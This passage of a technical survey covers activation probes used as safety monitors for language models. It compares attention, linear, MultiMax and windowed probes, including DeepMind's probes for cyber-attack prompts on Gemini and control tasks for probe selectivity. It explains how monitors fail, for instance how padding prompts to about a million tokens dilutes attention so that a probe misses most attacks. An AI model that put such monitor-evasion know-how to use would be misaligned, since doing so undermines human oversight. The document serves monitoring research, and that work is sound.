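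The mean-pooled probes did better when trained with L-BFGS than with AdamW. Eight-head attention probes always beat the mean-pooled probes trained with AdamW, but beat those trained with L-BFGS only most of the time. Some of the ties therefore come from training the linear probe with a better optimiser. The optimiser can't explain all of them, because the one-head attention probe had mixed results even against mean-pooled probes trained with AdamW.

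Slow training might also explain why attention probes with eight heads did not clearly beat last-token probes on the Neurons in a Haystack datasets. With a zero query and a position weight $m$, the last token of a long text gets a share $1 - e^{-m}$ of the attention weight, so $m$ must reach about 4.6 for that share to be 99%. An AdamW update usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate, so 500 steps at a rate of 0.001, for example, would bring $m$ from zero to about 0.5, which gives the last token only 39%. The query can also learn to favour the last token, but only if something in that token's hidden state distinguishes it from the others.

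### How much the random start matters

For each probe design, Kramár and colleagues compared the best of their 100 random seeds, judged by validation loss, with the seed whose validation loss was the median. The loss here is their weighted error rate on attacks and harmless prompts:

| Probe | Test loss, median seed | Test loss, seed chosen on validation data | Test loss, best seed on test data |
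|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

The linear probe barely varies between seeds, as expected for a convex problem. The attention probe's best seed has half the loss of the chosen one, but picking it would have required looking at the test data. The validation data covered fewer kinds of prompt than the test data, and Kramár and colleagues think a better mix of validation prompts might have led to a seed closer to the best one.

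Across all designs, choosing the seed on validation data lowered the test loss by an average of 0.008 and a median of 0.003. Switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design lowered it by almost 0.04. Kramár and colleagues therefore advise working on the design before running many seeds, though they still recommend several seeds because single runs vary so much.

Some of that 0.04 may come from the probes' training settings rather than their design. The same researchers tested their probes on public datasets, mostly on ethics, truthfulness and news topics, using Gemma-2 9B. Their attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975 and their linear probe 0.814. Logistic regression, which is also a linear probe, had a median of 0.944 in results from Kantamneni and colleagues on the same datasets and model. On a dataset about virtue ethics, the researchers' linear probe scored 0.67 and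 the logistic regression 0.99.

Logistic regression is also a linear probe and scored higher, so the score of 0.814 wasn't the limit of linear decoding. Kramár and colleagues attribute the low score to training settings that they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. These include 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, enough to move each weight by only about 0.1. Their attention probe beats their own linear probe by 0.161 but beats the logistic regression by only 0.031, so about four fifths of the apparent gain came from training the baseline poorly. The remaining gain can't be attributed to attention alone, because this attention probe includes an MLP. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the MLP may also explain why it scored 0.94 on commonsense morality, where Kantamneni and colleagues had reported 0.86.

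Comparing attention designs with each other avoids the problem of the weak linear baseline. On the cyber data, the median seed's test loss was 0.038 for the plain attention probe and 0.027 for a variant that pools within short windows. The 0.011 difference is still several times the typical gain from choosing a seed.

### When one class is rare

An attention probe has to learn from the label of a text both what the evidence looks like and where to find it. If one class is rare, the probe has few texts to learn this from. Bakker and Louizos (2026) ran into this problem in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, while building probes that transfer between models. Six models responded to prompts from two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and a separate model labeled each response safe or unsafe. Each dataset provided 600 training prompts,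 and unsafe responses were the minority.

To make the probes portable, they described each token by its angles to 600 reference examples instead of by its hidden state. On these features, a one-head attention probe was consistently and substantially worse than a linear probe with mean pooling. Giving errors on the rare class more weight in the loss helped the attention probe a lot but didn't close the gap.

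Balancing the classes barely changed the mean-pooled probe's AUROC on the model that supplied its training data (+0.4 points on BeaverTails and −0.2 on Toxic-chat). On other models, balancing lowered AUROC by 2.1 and 0.9 points. In logistic regression, changing the class balance mostly shifts the bias, which moves the threshold without changing the ranking. Attention probes may respond differently because their ranking also depends on a learned query. If 5% of 600 responses were unsafe, the query would have to be learned from only 30 unsafe examples.

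Class imbalance can't fully explain the attention probe's large deficit. On BeaverTails responses from the same model that supplied its training data, the balanced attention probe came close to mean pooling on short responses but did much worse on long ones. Attention and mean pooling also performed about equally well on ordinary hidden states with the same skewed labels. The large deficit appeared only when Bakker and Louizos combined attention with angle features, and they don't determine its cause.

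Their results on ordinary hidden states show that, with 600 examples, extra capacity can lower a probe's AUROC. On a scale where a perfect AUROC is 100, a mean-pooled MLP probe scored 92.5 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Toxic-chat, while the linear probe scored 96.5 and 88.6.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a much more extreme imbalance to find out whether a probe could learn to detect a rare kind of misbehaviour from a few confirmed cases. They trained 13 versions of four probe types to detect spam from Gemma-2-9B's hidden states and dishonesty from Llama-3.3-70B's. The training sets contained as few as one positive example, with either an equal number of negatives or a large fixed number (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). Half of each test set was positive.

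With one to ten positives, the large set of negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, compared with balanced training. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam from the real examples. The four types of probe responded differently:

| Probe type | Correction for rare positives | Result on spam |
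|---|---|---|
| Linear, on pooled hidden states | Weighted loss | Moderate gains from synthetic spam, tapering off at the largest amounts |
| Linear, on pooled sparse-autoencoder features | Weighted loss | Still improving with 10 to 20 times as much spam |
| Cosine similarity to the average of each class | None needed, since it compares class averages | Much worse as the share of synthetic spam grew |
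| Attention | None listed | Lower AUROC with many negatives, but often a high detection rate at 1% false alarms after balanced training |

Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that large numbers of negatives overwhelm the attention probe. The difference in loss functions could produce the same result. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, the weighted loss counts each positive 175 times as much as a negative. Positives make up 0.6% of the examples, so without weighting, a probe that predicts 0.6% for every example has a loss of only 0.035.

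Early stopping may have hurt the attention probe further. Its training stops after ten epochs without an improvement of 0.005, which is a seventh of the total it could still gain from reading the text. An attention probe with a weighted loss might do much better, so it's unclear from this experiment whether learned pooling itself needs more positive examples.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both probes should read the same tokens. The comparison behind the gap between 87.98% and 31.85% in *Reasoning Theater* doesn't meet this condition, because the linear probe read a single token. The best fixed pooling rule varies between tasks, so the baselines should include at least the last token and the mean. Another useful baseline is an attention probe trained with its query and position weights fixed at zero. It uses the same code, optimiser and value vector but has to weight all tokens equally,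 so comparing it with the full attention probe isolates the effect of the learned weights almost perfectly.

Each probe also needs its own tuning, including the choice of layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose its detection layer with a mean-pooled probe and then tested the attention probe at that layer, which gives mean pooling a slight advantage. A learning rate that suits an attention probe can leave a linear probe far from its best solution, as happened to Kramár and colleagues. Running standard logistic regression until it converges takes little compute and is a useful check on any linear baseline. For the attention probe, the grid of settings searched should extend far enough that the best one isn't at its edge.

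Attention probes need to be trained with several random seeds, which linear probes hardly need. Researchers can report the median and the spread, or choose a seed on validation data, but picking the best seed on the test set would favour whichever probe varies more. McKenzie and colleagues averaged the scores of three attention probes, which is a reasonable way to reduce the effect of a bad start. But if only one type of probe is averaged, the comparison includes the effect of averaging as well as that of attention.

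Both probes should use the same training texts, class weights and token filtering. A larger probe may need more examples before its advantage appears, so results at several training sizes are more informative than a single score. With 200 test texts and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a small lead could easily be chance. Scoring both probes on the same texts and resampling those texts gives a better estimate of the uncertainty in the difference.

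Researchers should also report how many training runs failed. An AUROC of exactly 0.500, like that of the attention probe Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained on MMLU-Pro, suggests that training failed, so it can't be used to judge whether the hidden states contain the answer.

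## Long inputs: why softmax weights dilute, and what replaces them

An attention probe that detects the evidence in short texts can miss it in long ones, because every extra token takes some of the softmax weight away from the few that matter. This is a problem for monitoring deployed models, where the input may include whole codebases.

### From 100 tokens to 100,000

In the earlier example, one informative token among 100 had a query score of 8 and a vote of 10, and all other tokens had query scores and votes of 0. If the scores stay the same and the text grows to $n$ tokens, the informative token's weight is

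$$\alpha = \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + n - 1}$$

| Tokens in the text | Weight of the informative token | Attention probe's output | Mean-pooled output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.968 | 9.68 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.749 | 7.49 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.230 | 2.30 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.029 | 0.29 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.00001 |

The informative token always has 2,981 times as much weight as any other single token. But in a text of 100,000 tokens, the others together have about 34 times its weight.

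The same thing happens with any query vector whose scores stay within a fixed range. If the highest and lowest query scores in a text differ by at most $\delta$, no token can have a weight above

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves this for attention heads inside transformers and calls the effect dispersion. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the entropy of the weights, divided by $\log n$, approaches 1, the value for a plain average. In the example, this ratio rises from 0.06 at 100 tokens to 0.98 at 100,000. A position bias escapes the limit because it grows with the length of the text, but it can only favour the beginning or the end.

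A smaller output can still be correct. If the threshold is zero, 0.29 still counts as "yes". *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) makes a similar point about transformer layers, where a later normalisation step can scale a diluted signal back up. A probe has no such step, and its uninformative tokens rarely have votes of exactly zero. To answer "no" on harmless texts, which contain only ordinary tokens, the probe must give those tokens votes that average below the threshold.

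Suppose each ordinary token has a vote of −1. Before softmax normalization, the informative token contributes $2{,}981 \times 10 = 29{,}810$ and each ordinary token contributes −1, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no" once the text has more than 29,810 ordinary tokens. A mean-pooled linear probe with the same votes would change its answer after more than ten, so learned weights delay the failure but don't prevent it.

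Long texts also contain more tokens that resemble the evidence. If one ordinary token in every thousand also had a query score of 8, a text of 100,000 tokens would contain about 100 such tokens, and the informative token's weight would fall from 0.029 to about 0.007. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) finds that such competing content causes most of the decline in language models' ability to retrieve facts as prompts get longer. That result concerns the models' own attention, but tokens compete for softmax weight in the same way in a probe.

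### Why short training texts don't correct it

To keep a weight of 0.968 in a text of 100,000 tokens, the informative token would need a query score of about 14.9 instead of 8. In training on texts of 100 tokens, raising the score above 8 would barely reduce the loss. With an output of 9.68, the cross-entropy loss on a positive example is already about 0.00006. A query that put all the weight on the informative token would raise the output to 10, but reduce the loss by less than 0.00002. Weight decay, if the researchers use it, also pulls the query vector towards zero.

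Held-out texts of the same length don't reveal the problem either, since the probe classifies them correctly. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) describes the same pattern in very small transformers, whose outputs are precise on short sequences but become diluted on longer ones with the same parameters.

### Probes for cyber attacks on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues encountered this failure in a Google DeepMind study published in January 2026. They trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with a cyber attack. The training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts (fewer than 10,000 tokens each), 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The paper also lists harmless cybersecurity questions as training data, but doesn't include them in these counts.

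The researchers used long prompts only for testing. They started with short requests, had Gemini recall public code repositories on related topics, and added the code until each prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last repository.

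Each probe had one decision threshold for prompts of every length, chosen on validation data that contained no long prompts. To compare probes, the researchers combined nine error rates $e_i$, one for each kind of test prompt, into a weighted error:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The stated error weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity prompts. A probe that rarely flags ordinary prompts can therefore have a low weighted error even if it misses many attacks.

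### Replacing the softmax over the whole text

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe drops the query vector and takes the highest vote in each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\; v_h^\top y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is token $j$'s hidden state after a two-layer MLP of width 100, the same transformation their attention probe uses. In the example, a one-head MultiMax probe outputs 10 whether the text has 100 tokens or a million. Adding tokens to the end of a text can never lower the probe's output, because the earlier tokens' hidden states don't change and each maximum can only stay the same or rise. Other researchers now use MultiMax as a baseline, for example in *Speculative Probing* (2026), which tests probes on unsafe prompts and repetitive reasoning.

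Their other design keeps the attention weights but applies them only within short windows. For one head and a window of $w$ tokens ending at position $t$, it computes

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \exp(q^\top y_j)\; v^\top y_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \exp(q^\top y_j)}, \qquad f = \max_t \bar v_t$$

The default is ten heads and a window of ten tokens. The informative token now shares the softmax with at most nine others, so its weight is at least 0.997 however long the text is. McKenzie and colleagues had introduced the same rule with plain averages instead of attention weights, and Kramár and colleagues note that taking a maximum over local windows was well established in text classification.

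The windowed probe is also less sensitive than MultiMax to isolated high votes. Suppose a harmless token has a vote of 10 and a query score of 0, and its nine neighbours have votes of −1 and the same query score. MultiMax outputs 10, while the window's average is only 0.1. A token with a high vote can raise the windowed output much further only if it also has a high query score or its neighbours also have high votes.

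To reduce dilution inside language models, researchers have changed the softmax itself. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes multiplying the scores by a factor proportional to $\log n$. In the example, a factor that leaves the scores unchanged at 100 tokens would raise the informative token's score to 20 at 100,000 tokens, and its weight to 0.9998. This corrects for the number of ordinary tokens, but not for other tokens that score as high as the informative one, because their scores are multiplied by the same factor. The paper also tests restricting attention to selected documents, which removes most tokens before the softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces the softmax with entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero.

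### What the windows gained

| Probe | Training prompts | Missed long attacks | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear | Short | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | Short | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention within windows | Short | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention | Short and long | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The attention probe trained on short prompts missed almost nine in ten long attacks and raised no false alarms on harmless long prompts, as expected from dilution. Kramár and colleagues write that softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", but in their own results this probe undertriggered. The windowed probe, which they selected for further experiments, missed far fewer attacks but raised some false alarms.

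A simpler remedy might be to lower the threshold for long prompts. In the example with votes of −1, the attention probe's output for a text of 100,000 tokens is −0.68 if the text contains the evidence and −1 if it doesn't. A threshold between those values would separate the two cases, as long as the ordinary votes didn't vary too much. The table uses one threshold for all lengths, so it can't show whether this would have worked.

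The published weighted errors match the individual error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2 instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the four errors would be about 12.3%, 7.3%, 4.2% and 3.9%, so the order would be the same.

In the published totals, the windowed probe's weighted error is 0.89 percentage points lower than the attention probe's. When the totals are broken down by prompt type, catching more long attacks lowered the error by about 1.5 points, while more false alarms on ordinary prompts, short and long, raised it by about 0.7. Smaller changes on other prompts account for the rest. The attention probe's error is 2.65 points lower than the linear probe's, but only about 0.2 points of that difference come from long attacks.

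The attention probe has an MLP that the linear probe lacks, so its advantage over the linear probe isn't due to attention alone. Comparing it with the windowed probe is cleaner, because both use the same MLP and differ mainly in whether the softmax covers the whole text or ten tokens.

To check whether the windowed probe's lead was due to chance, the researchers repeatedly resampled their 100 random seeds and each time chose the seed that did best on validation data. The windowed probe had a lower test error than the attention probe in more than 99.6% of the comparisons. This check accounts for variation between seeds but not for the limited number of test prompts. The miss rates of the probes trained on short prompts are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the attention probe would have missed 203 and the windowed probe seven. A difference as small as 3.03% versus 1.34%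 could easily be chance.

The test also suits windowed probes well, because the researchers built each long attack by adding code to a short request, which kept the evidence in one place. But the windowed probe also did better on multi-turn attacks, where the intent emerges gradually. It missed 26.25% of them, compared with 35.91% for the attention probe. This is probably because the hidden states in a late window already carry context from earlier turns, even though the probe reads only ten tokens at a time.

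### The price of a maximum

Taking a maximum makes missed attacks rare, but it can cause many false alarms:

| Probe | Missed long attacks | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in testing | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| Linear, highest exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |

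The maximum token score is more likely to be abnormally high in a long text. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless text of 10,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. A threshold chosen on short prompts doesn't account for this increase.

With 20 heads, the output is the sum of 20 maxima, each of which can come from a different token, so small increases in each can push the total over the threshold. This may be why this version did so badly. The threshold also mattered. When the researchers counted missed attacks a fifth as heavily, which favours higher thresholds, the 20-head version raised false alarms on 23.40% of harmless long prompts and still missed only 0.87% of long attacks. Having many heads isn't a problem in itself, since the windowed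 probe with 20 heads raised false alarms on only 1.0% of harmless long prompts under the original weights.

The last two probes in the table also use different pooling rules in training and testing. The linear probe learned its weights under mean pooling, where one high vote hardly affects the result, but was tested with a rule that can let a few neighbouring high votes decide it. It missed few attacks, but its weighted error was higher than the original mean-pooled probe's 6.18%. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports a similar mismatch, in which computing directions from averaged hidden states and then scoring texts by their highest-scoring token was never better than reading the last token.

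AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, also found designs that use maxima. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. An early successful one was a MultiMax probe with learned weights for its heads. The final design used both the highest and the lowest values across the text, had a weighted error of 2.53%, and missed 4.76% of long attacks. Its training set contained no long prompts, but the search used some to score the candidates, so long prompts influenced the choice of design.

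### Training on long inputs, and other costs

The attention probe trained on long prompts had the lowest weighted error of any probe in the study, so softmax attention can handle inputs of this length. The 87.88% miss rate came from training on short prompts rather than from a limit on what the probe can represent. The windowed probe's error was nearly as low, even though its training data included no long prompts.

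Training on long prompts took 22 times as many resources as training on short ones. At Llama-3.3-70B's width of 8,192, the hidden states of a million tokens from a single layer take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Kramár and colleagues couldn't fit their long training set into their accelerators' memory, so they had to move data in and out throughout training.

However long the input, a monitor running the windowed probe needs to store only the last ten votes and query scores and the highest window average so far for each head. The researchers estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a detection prompt, missed 6.06% of long attacks, twice as many as the windowed probe, but its weighted error was lower, at 2.04%. When missed attacks counted a fifth as much, the ranking reversed,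 with an error of 0.88% for the windowed probe and 1.32% for Flash.

A cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the language model, can work better than either alone. One cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds on the test data, so the best cascades may look slightly better than they would on new prompts.

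### When training and test texts are alike

On the public ethics, truthfulness and news datasets, where the training and test texts came from the same source, Kramár and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.969 for the MultiMax versions, just below the plain attention probe's 0.975. The paper's detailed table gives slightly higher medians of 0.979 for both the MultiMax and windowed versions and 0.983 for plain attention. In both sets of figures, replacing the softmax didn't help when text length stayed the same between training and testing, and it may have slightly reduced accuracy. The plain attention probe's largest advantage over the windowed version was on commonsense morality, where it scored 0.94 against 0.91.

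A maximum can help on ordinary texts if the evidence is local. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) trained linear probes on five models to detect vulnerable code, which may contain only a few faulty lines. For each model, the researchers used cross-validation to choose among the mean, the last token, the maximum and the highest average in a sliding window. The choice was always either the maximum or the sliding window.

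*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) measured how max pooling's advantage over mean pooling changes with answer length in hallucination detection. On Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, max pooling beat mean pooling by 8.1 points of AUROC when answers averaged 237 tokens and by 12.1 points when they averaged 922. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the longer answers also came from different prompts and had a different mix of correct and incorrect labels, so length may not be the only cause.

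## How a probe can learn the task itself, and how control tasks detect it

A probe can score well even when the model has not worked out the property being predicted. The probe can memorise items that appear in both the training and test data, compute the property itself from input information still in the hidden states, or rely on something correlated with the property. Each of these needs a different control.

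### Memorising, computing and using a correlate

Memorisation is easiest to see in part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences, and many nearly always have the same tag. If a probe learns to identify "the" from its hidden state and label it as a determiner, it will almost always be right, regardless of what the model has computed about the sentence.

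A control task measures how much a probe can memorise in this way. Researchers can also keep the same item from appearing in both the training and test data. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, where probes predicted how many times a given letter occurs in a word, and no word appeared in more than one of the training, development and test sets. They argue that this separation makes a control task unnecessary.

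Such a split removes most, but not all, of the problem. Datta and colleagues read a word's hidden state at its last token, and two words may share a last token such as "ness", which contains two s's. Longer words also contain more of most letters, so a probe that could read only word length would still beat chance.

A probe can also compute the answer from simple facts about the input. "Play" is a noun in "the play" and a verb in "to play". Suppose the hidden state at "play" records only that word and the one before it. A linear probe can then combine the evidence from "the" and "play" to predict "noun", although the model has stored only the two words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, raise this possibility for probes of sentence encoders such as BERT. An attention probe has even more opportunity to do this, since it can collect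 such facts from every token in the text. An input baseline, which uses only the text or the first-layer embeddings, controls for this. If the baseline scores as high as the probe, the model's later layers may have contributed nothing.

The third possibility is a correlate, such as a keyword, the length of a text or a token's position in it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had to account for position in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took the hidden states that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B produced while reasoning step by step, and copied each one into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the state "recovering". Linear probes predicted this label from a single hidden state with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen over 25 tasks. But states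 from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could beat chance just by estimating how far into the reasoning a token is.

To test how much position could explain, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position. This kept each position's success rate but randomized which questions had states labeled as recovering. New probes trained on these labels could succeed only by using position. They reached an AUROC of 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen, so position accounts for little of the original scores.

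This control accounts only for the correlate that the researchers thought of. Some questions are probably easier than others and have more recovering states at every position. A probe that recognised easy questions would do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, and this difference would look like evidence that it could identify recovering states.

### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, for the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with grammatical annotations.

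To build the control task, they drew one tag at random for each distinct word, or word type. Common tags were more likely to be drawn than rare ones, so the overall mix of tags stayed similar. If "cat" drew the preposition tag, every occurrence of "cat" got that tag, in both the training and held-out sentences. They then trained a new probe of the same design on the same hidden states to predict the random tags, and scored it on the held-out sentences.

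The grammatical information in ELMo's hidden states doesn't help predict these tags. The probe has to identify each word from its hidden state and map it to the tag that word had in training, and learning the tag for "cat" doesn't help with the tag for "dog". The probe can learn the task only because words recur. If 96% of the words in the test sentences also occurred in training, and guesses on the rest are right 10% of the time, the best possible accuracy is 96.4%.

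Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The recurring item can also be a position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran a control in which each position had one fixed random label. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.615 on it for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, higher than on the labels shuffled within positions. The fixed labels measure how well a probe can exploit position when position alone determines the label, while the shuffled labels measure how much position helps given the actual success rate at each position.

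### Linear and multilayer probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with MLPs that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, without any measures to limit the probes:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
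| Parts of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, the MLPs beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but by more than 20 on the control task. That 0.1-point advantage could easily come from memorising words. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, scoring 71.2% on the control task. This score is less surprising given that accuracy counts every occurrence of a word, so a probe that has learned the tags of the most common words is already right on much of the text.

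For dependency edges, the probe has to identify the word that a given word depends on. Random tags wouldn't fit this task, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type a rule to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a learned matrix, much like the pairwise attention probe but with far more parameters. It scored 82.4% on the control task, which shows that a probe of this form can memorise a lot.

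The selectivities for the two tasks can't be compared directly. The dependency control has only three possible rules instead of 45 tags, so a probe that applied one rule to every word would be right about a third of the time. The real dependency task is also harder than tagging. A negative selectivity such as −0.7 means the probe did better on the control task than on the real one, but it doesn't prove that the probe solved the real task by memorising.

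*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) illustrates the same point on newer models, following probes through the training of two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Selectivity was negative at every stage on two measures of sentence structure, dependency length and dependency depth. But it rose steadily during training, so the change was informative even though the level was hard to interpret.

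### Limiting the probe's size and its training data

Shrinking the probes made them more selective on part-of-speech tagging. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of the one-layer MLP from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.1 points, to 97.2%, while its accuracy on random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, so its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, so that it scores tags using only ten directions in the hidden state, raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0. The real task evidently needed little of the probes' original capacity.

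The trade-off was worse for dependency edges. Strong weight decay raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, but its accuracy on real edges dropped from 92.3% to 90.5%. The accuracy may have dropped because the weaker probe could memorise less, or because it could no longer extract syntax that ELMo encodes in a nonlinear form. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge the second possibility and say that an MLP can be the better choice in such cases, if researchers also tune it for selectivity.

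Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training, was the usual way to limit a probe at the time. It didn't reliably help the MLPs, and at a rate of 0.4 it lowered the one-layer MLP's selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 4.1. But it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, compared with 7.9 for the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand, and also improved its accuracy on the real task. Whether a method works may therefore depend on the kind of probe.

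They also cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and to 400. For parts of speech, this increased selectivity, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate label for every word. Some of the increase is automatic, because with fewer training sentences, more of the test words are new, which lowers the control task score that even a probe with perfect memory could reach. For dependency edges, the smaller training sets significantly reduced accuracy on the real task.

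### Comparing layers

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. The linear probe's selectivity points the other way:

| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the word embeddings, and use it to guess the tag. The word is harder to identify from the second layer, yet the probe does almost as well there, which suggests that it relies more on information ELMo has computed from context. This is plausible, but these scores don't show which layer represents parts of speech better, because the second layer's higher selectivity comes entirely from its lower score on the control task, which involves no grammar.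 The second layer also doesn't have higher selectivity with every probe. On dependency edges, the bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

These figures all come from a small recurrent model older than today's language models, and later experiments have produced quite different ones. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained an MLP probe on RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019. The probe scored 96% on parts of speech and 63% on the control task, giving a selectivity of 33 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the one-layer MLP on ELMo.

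The difference may come from the experimental setup rather than the model. Starace and colleagues used 17 tags and a different treebank, and they stopped training on the control task after as many updates as the real task had needed. Random labels for thousands of words probably take longer to learn than real tags, so training may have ended well before the control probe had memorised all it could. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) also reports that MLP probes on BERT and a small Llama model were less accurate on control tasks than on real ones, in all five tasks it tested. MLP probes can therefore be more selective than they were on ELMo, and researchers have to measure selectivity again for each new model and dataset.

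### The objection that control accuracy depends on the model

Control tasks are meant to isolate the probe's contribution, on the assumption that a model cannot encode random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If control accuracy reflected only the probe, it should be about the same for both sets of hidden states.

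They compared a linear probe and an MLP with their own method, which adds no classifier. It places 200 learned vectors in front of the input and reads the tag from GPT-2's next-token prediction. Training adjusts these vectors and leaves the model unchanged.

| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
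| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% | 5.48 |
| MLP | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% | 2.18 |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% | 3.08 |
| Always the most common tag | 12.58% | 6.58% | 6.00 | 12.58% | 6.58% | 6.00 |

Control accuracy fell sharply for all three methods when GPT-2's weights were random. The probe learns the arbitrary labels, but it can attach a label to "cat" only if it can identify the word from the hidden state, and training GPT-2 makes that easier.

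An untrained network can also give higher control accuracy than a trained one. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and their linear probe got 75.7% on the control task, more than on either of ELMo's trained layers. The untrained network had evidently not obscured the word vectors, whereas randomising GPT-2 scrambled everything, including its own. Control accuracy thus depends on how easily the probe can identify the words, whether or not the network has been trained.

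Li and colleagues also found that the ranking of the three methods depends on the test. Prompting ranks worst by selectivity on the trained model but best on the random model, where a good probe should have low accuracy because there is nothing to find. There, prompting barely beats always choosing the most common tag. They conclude that prompting learns little by itself and that the control task gives a misleading measure of it.

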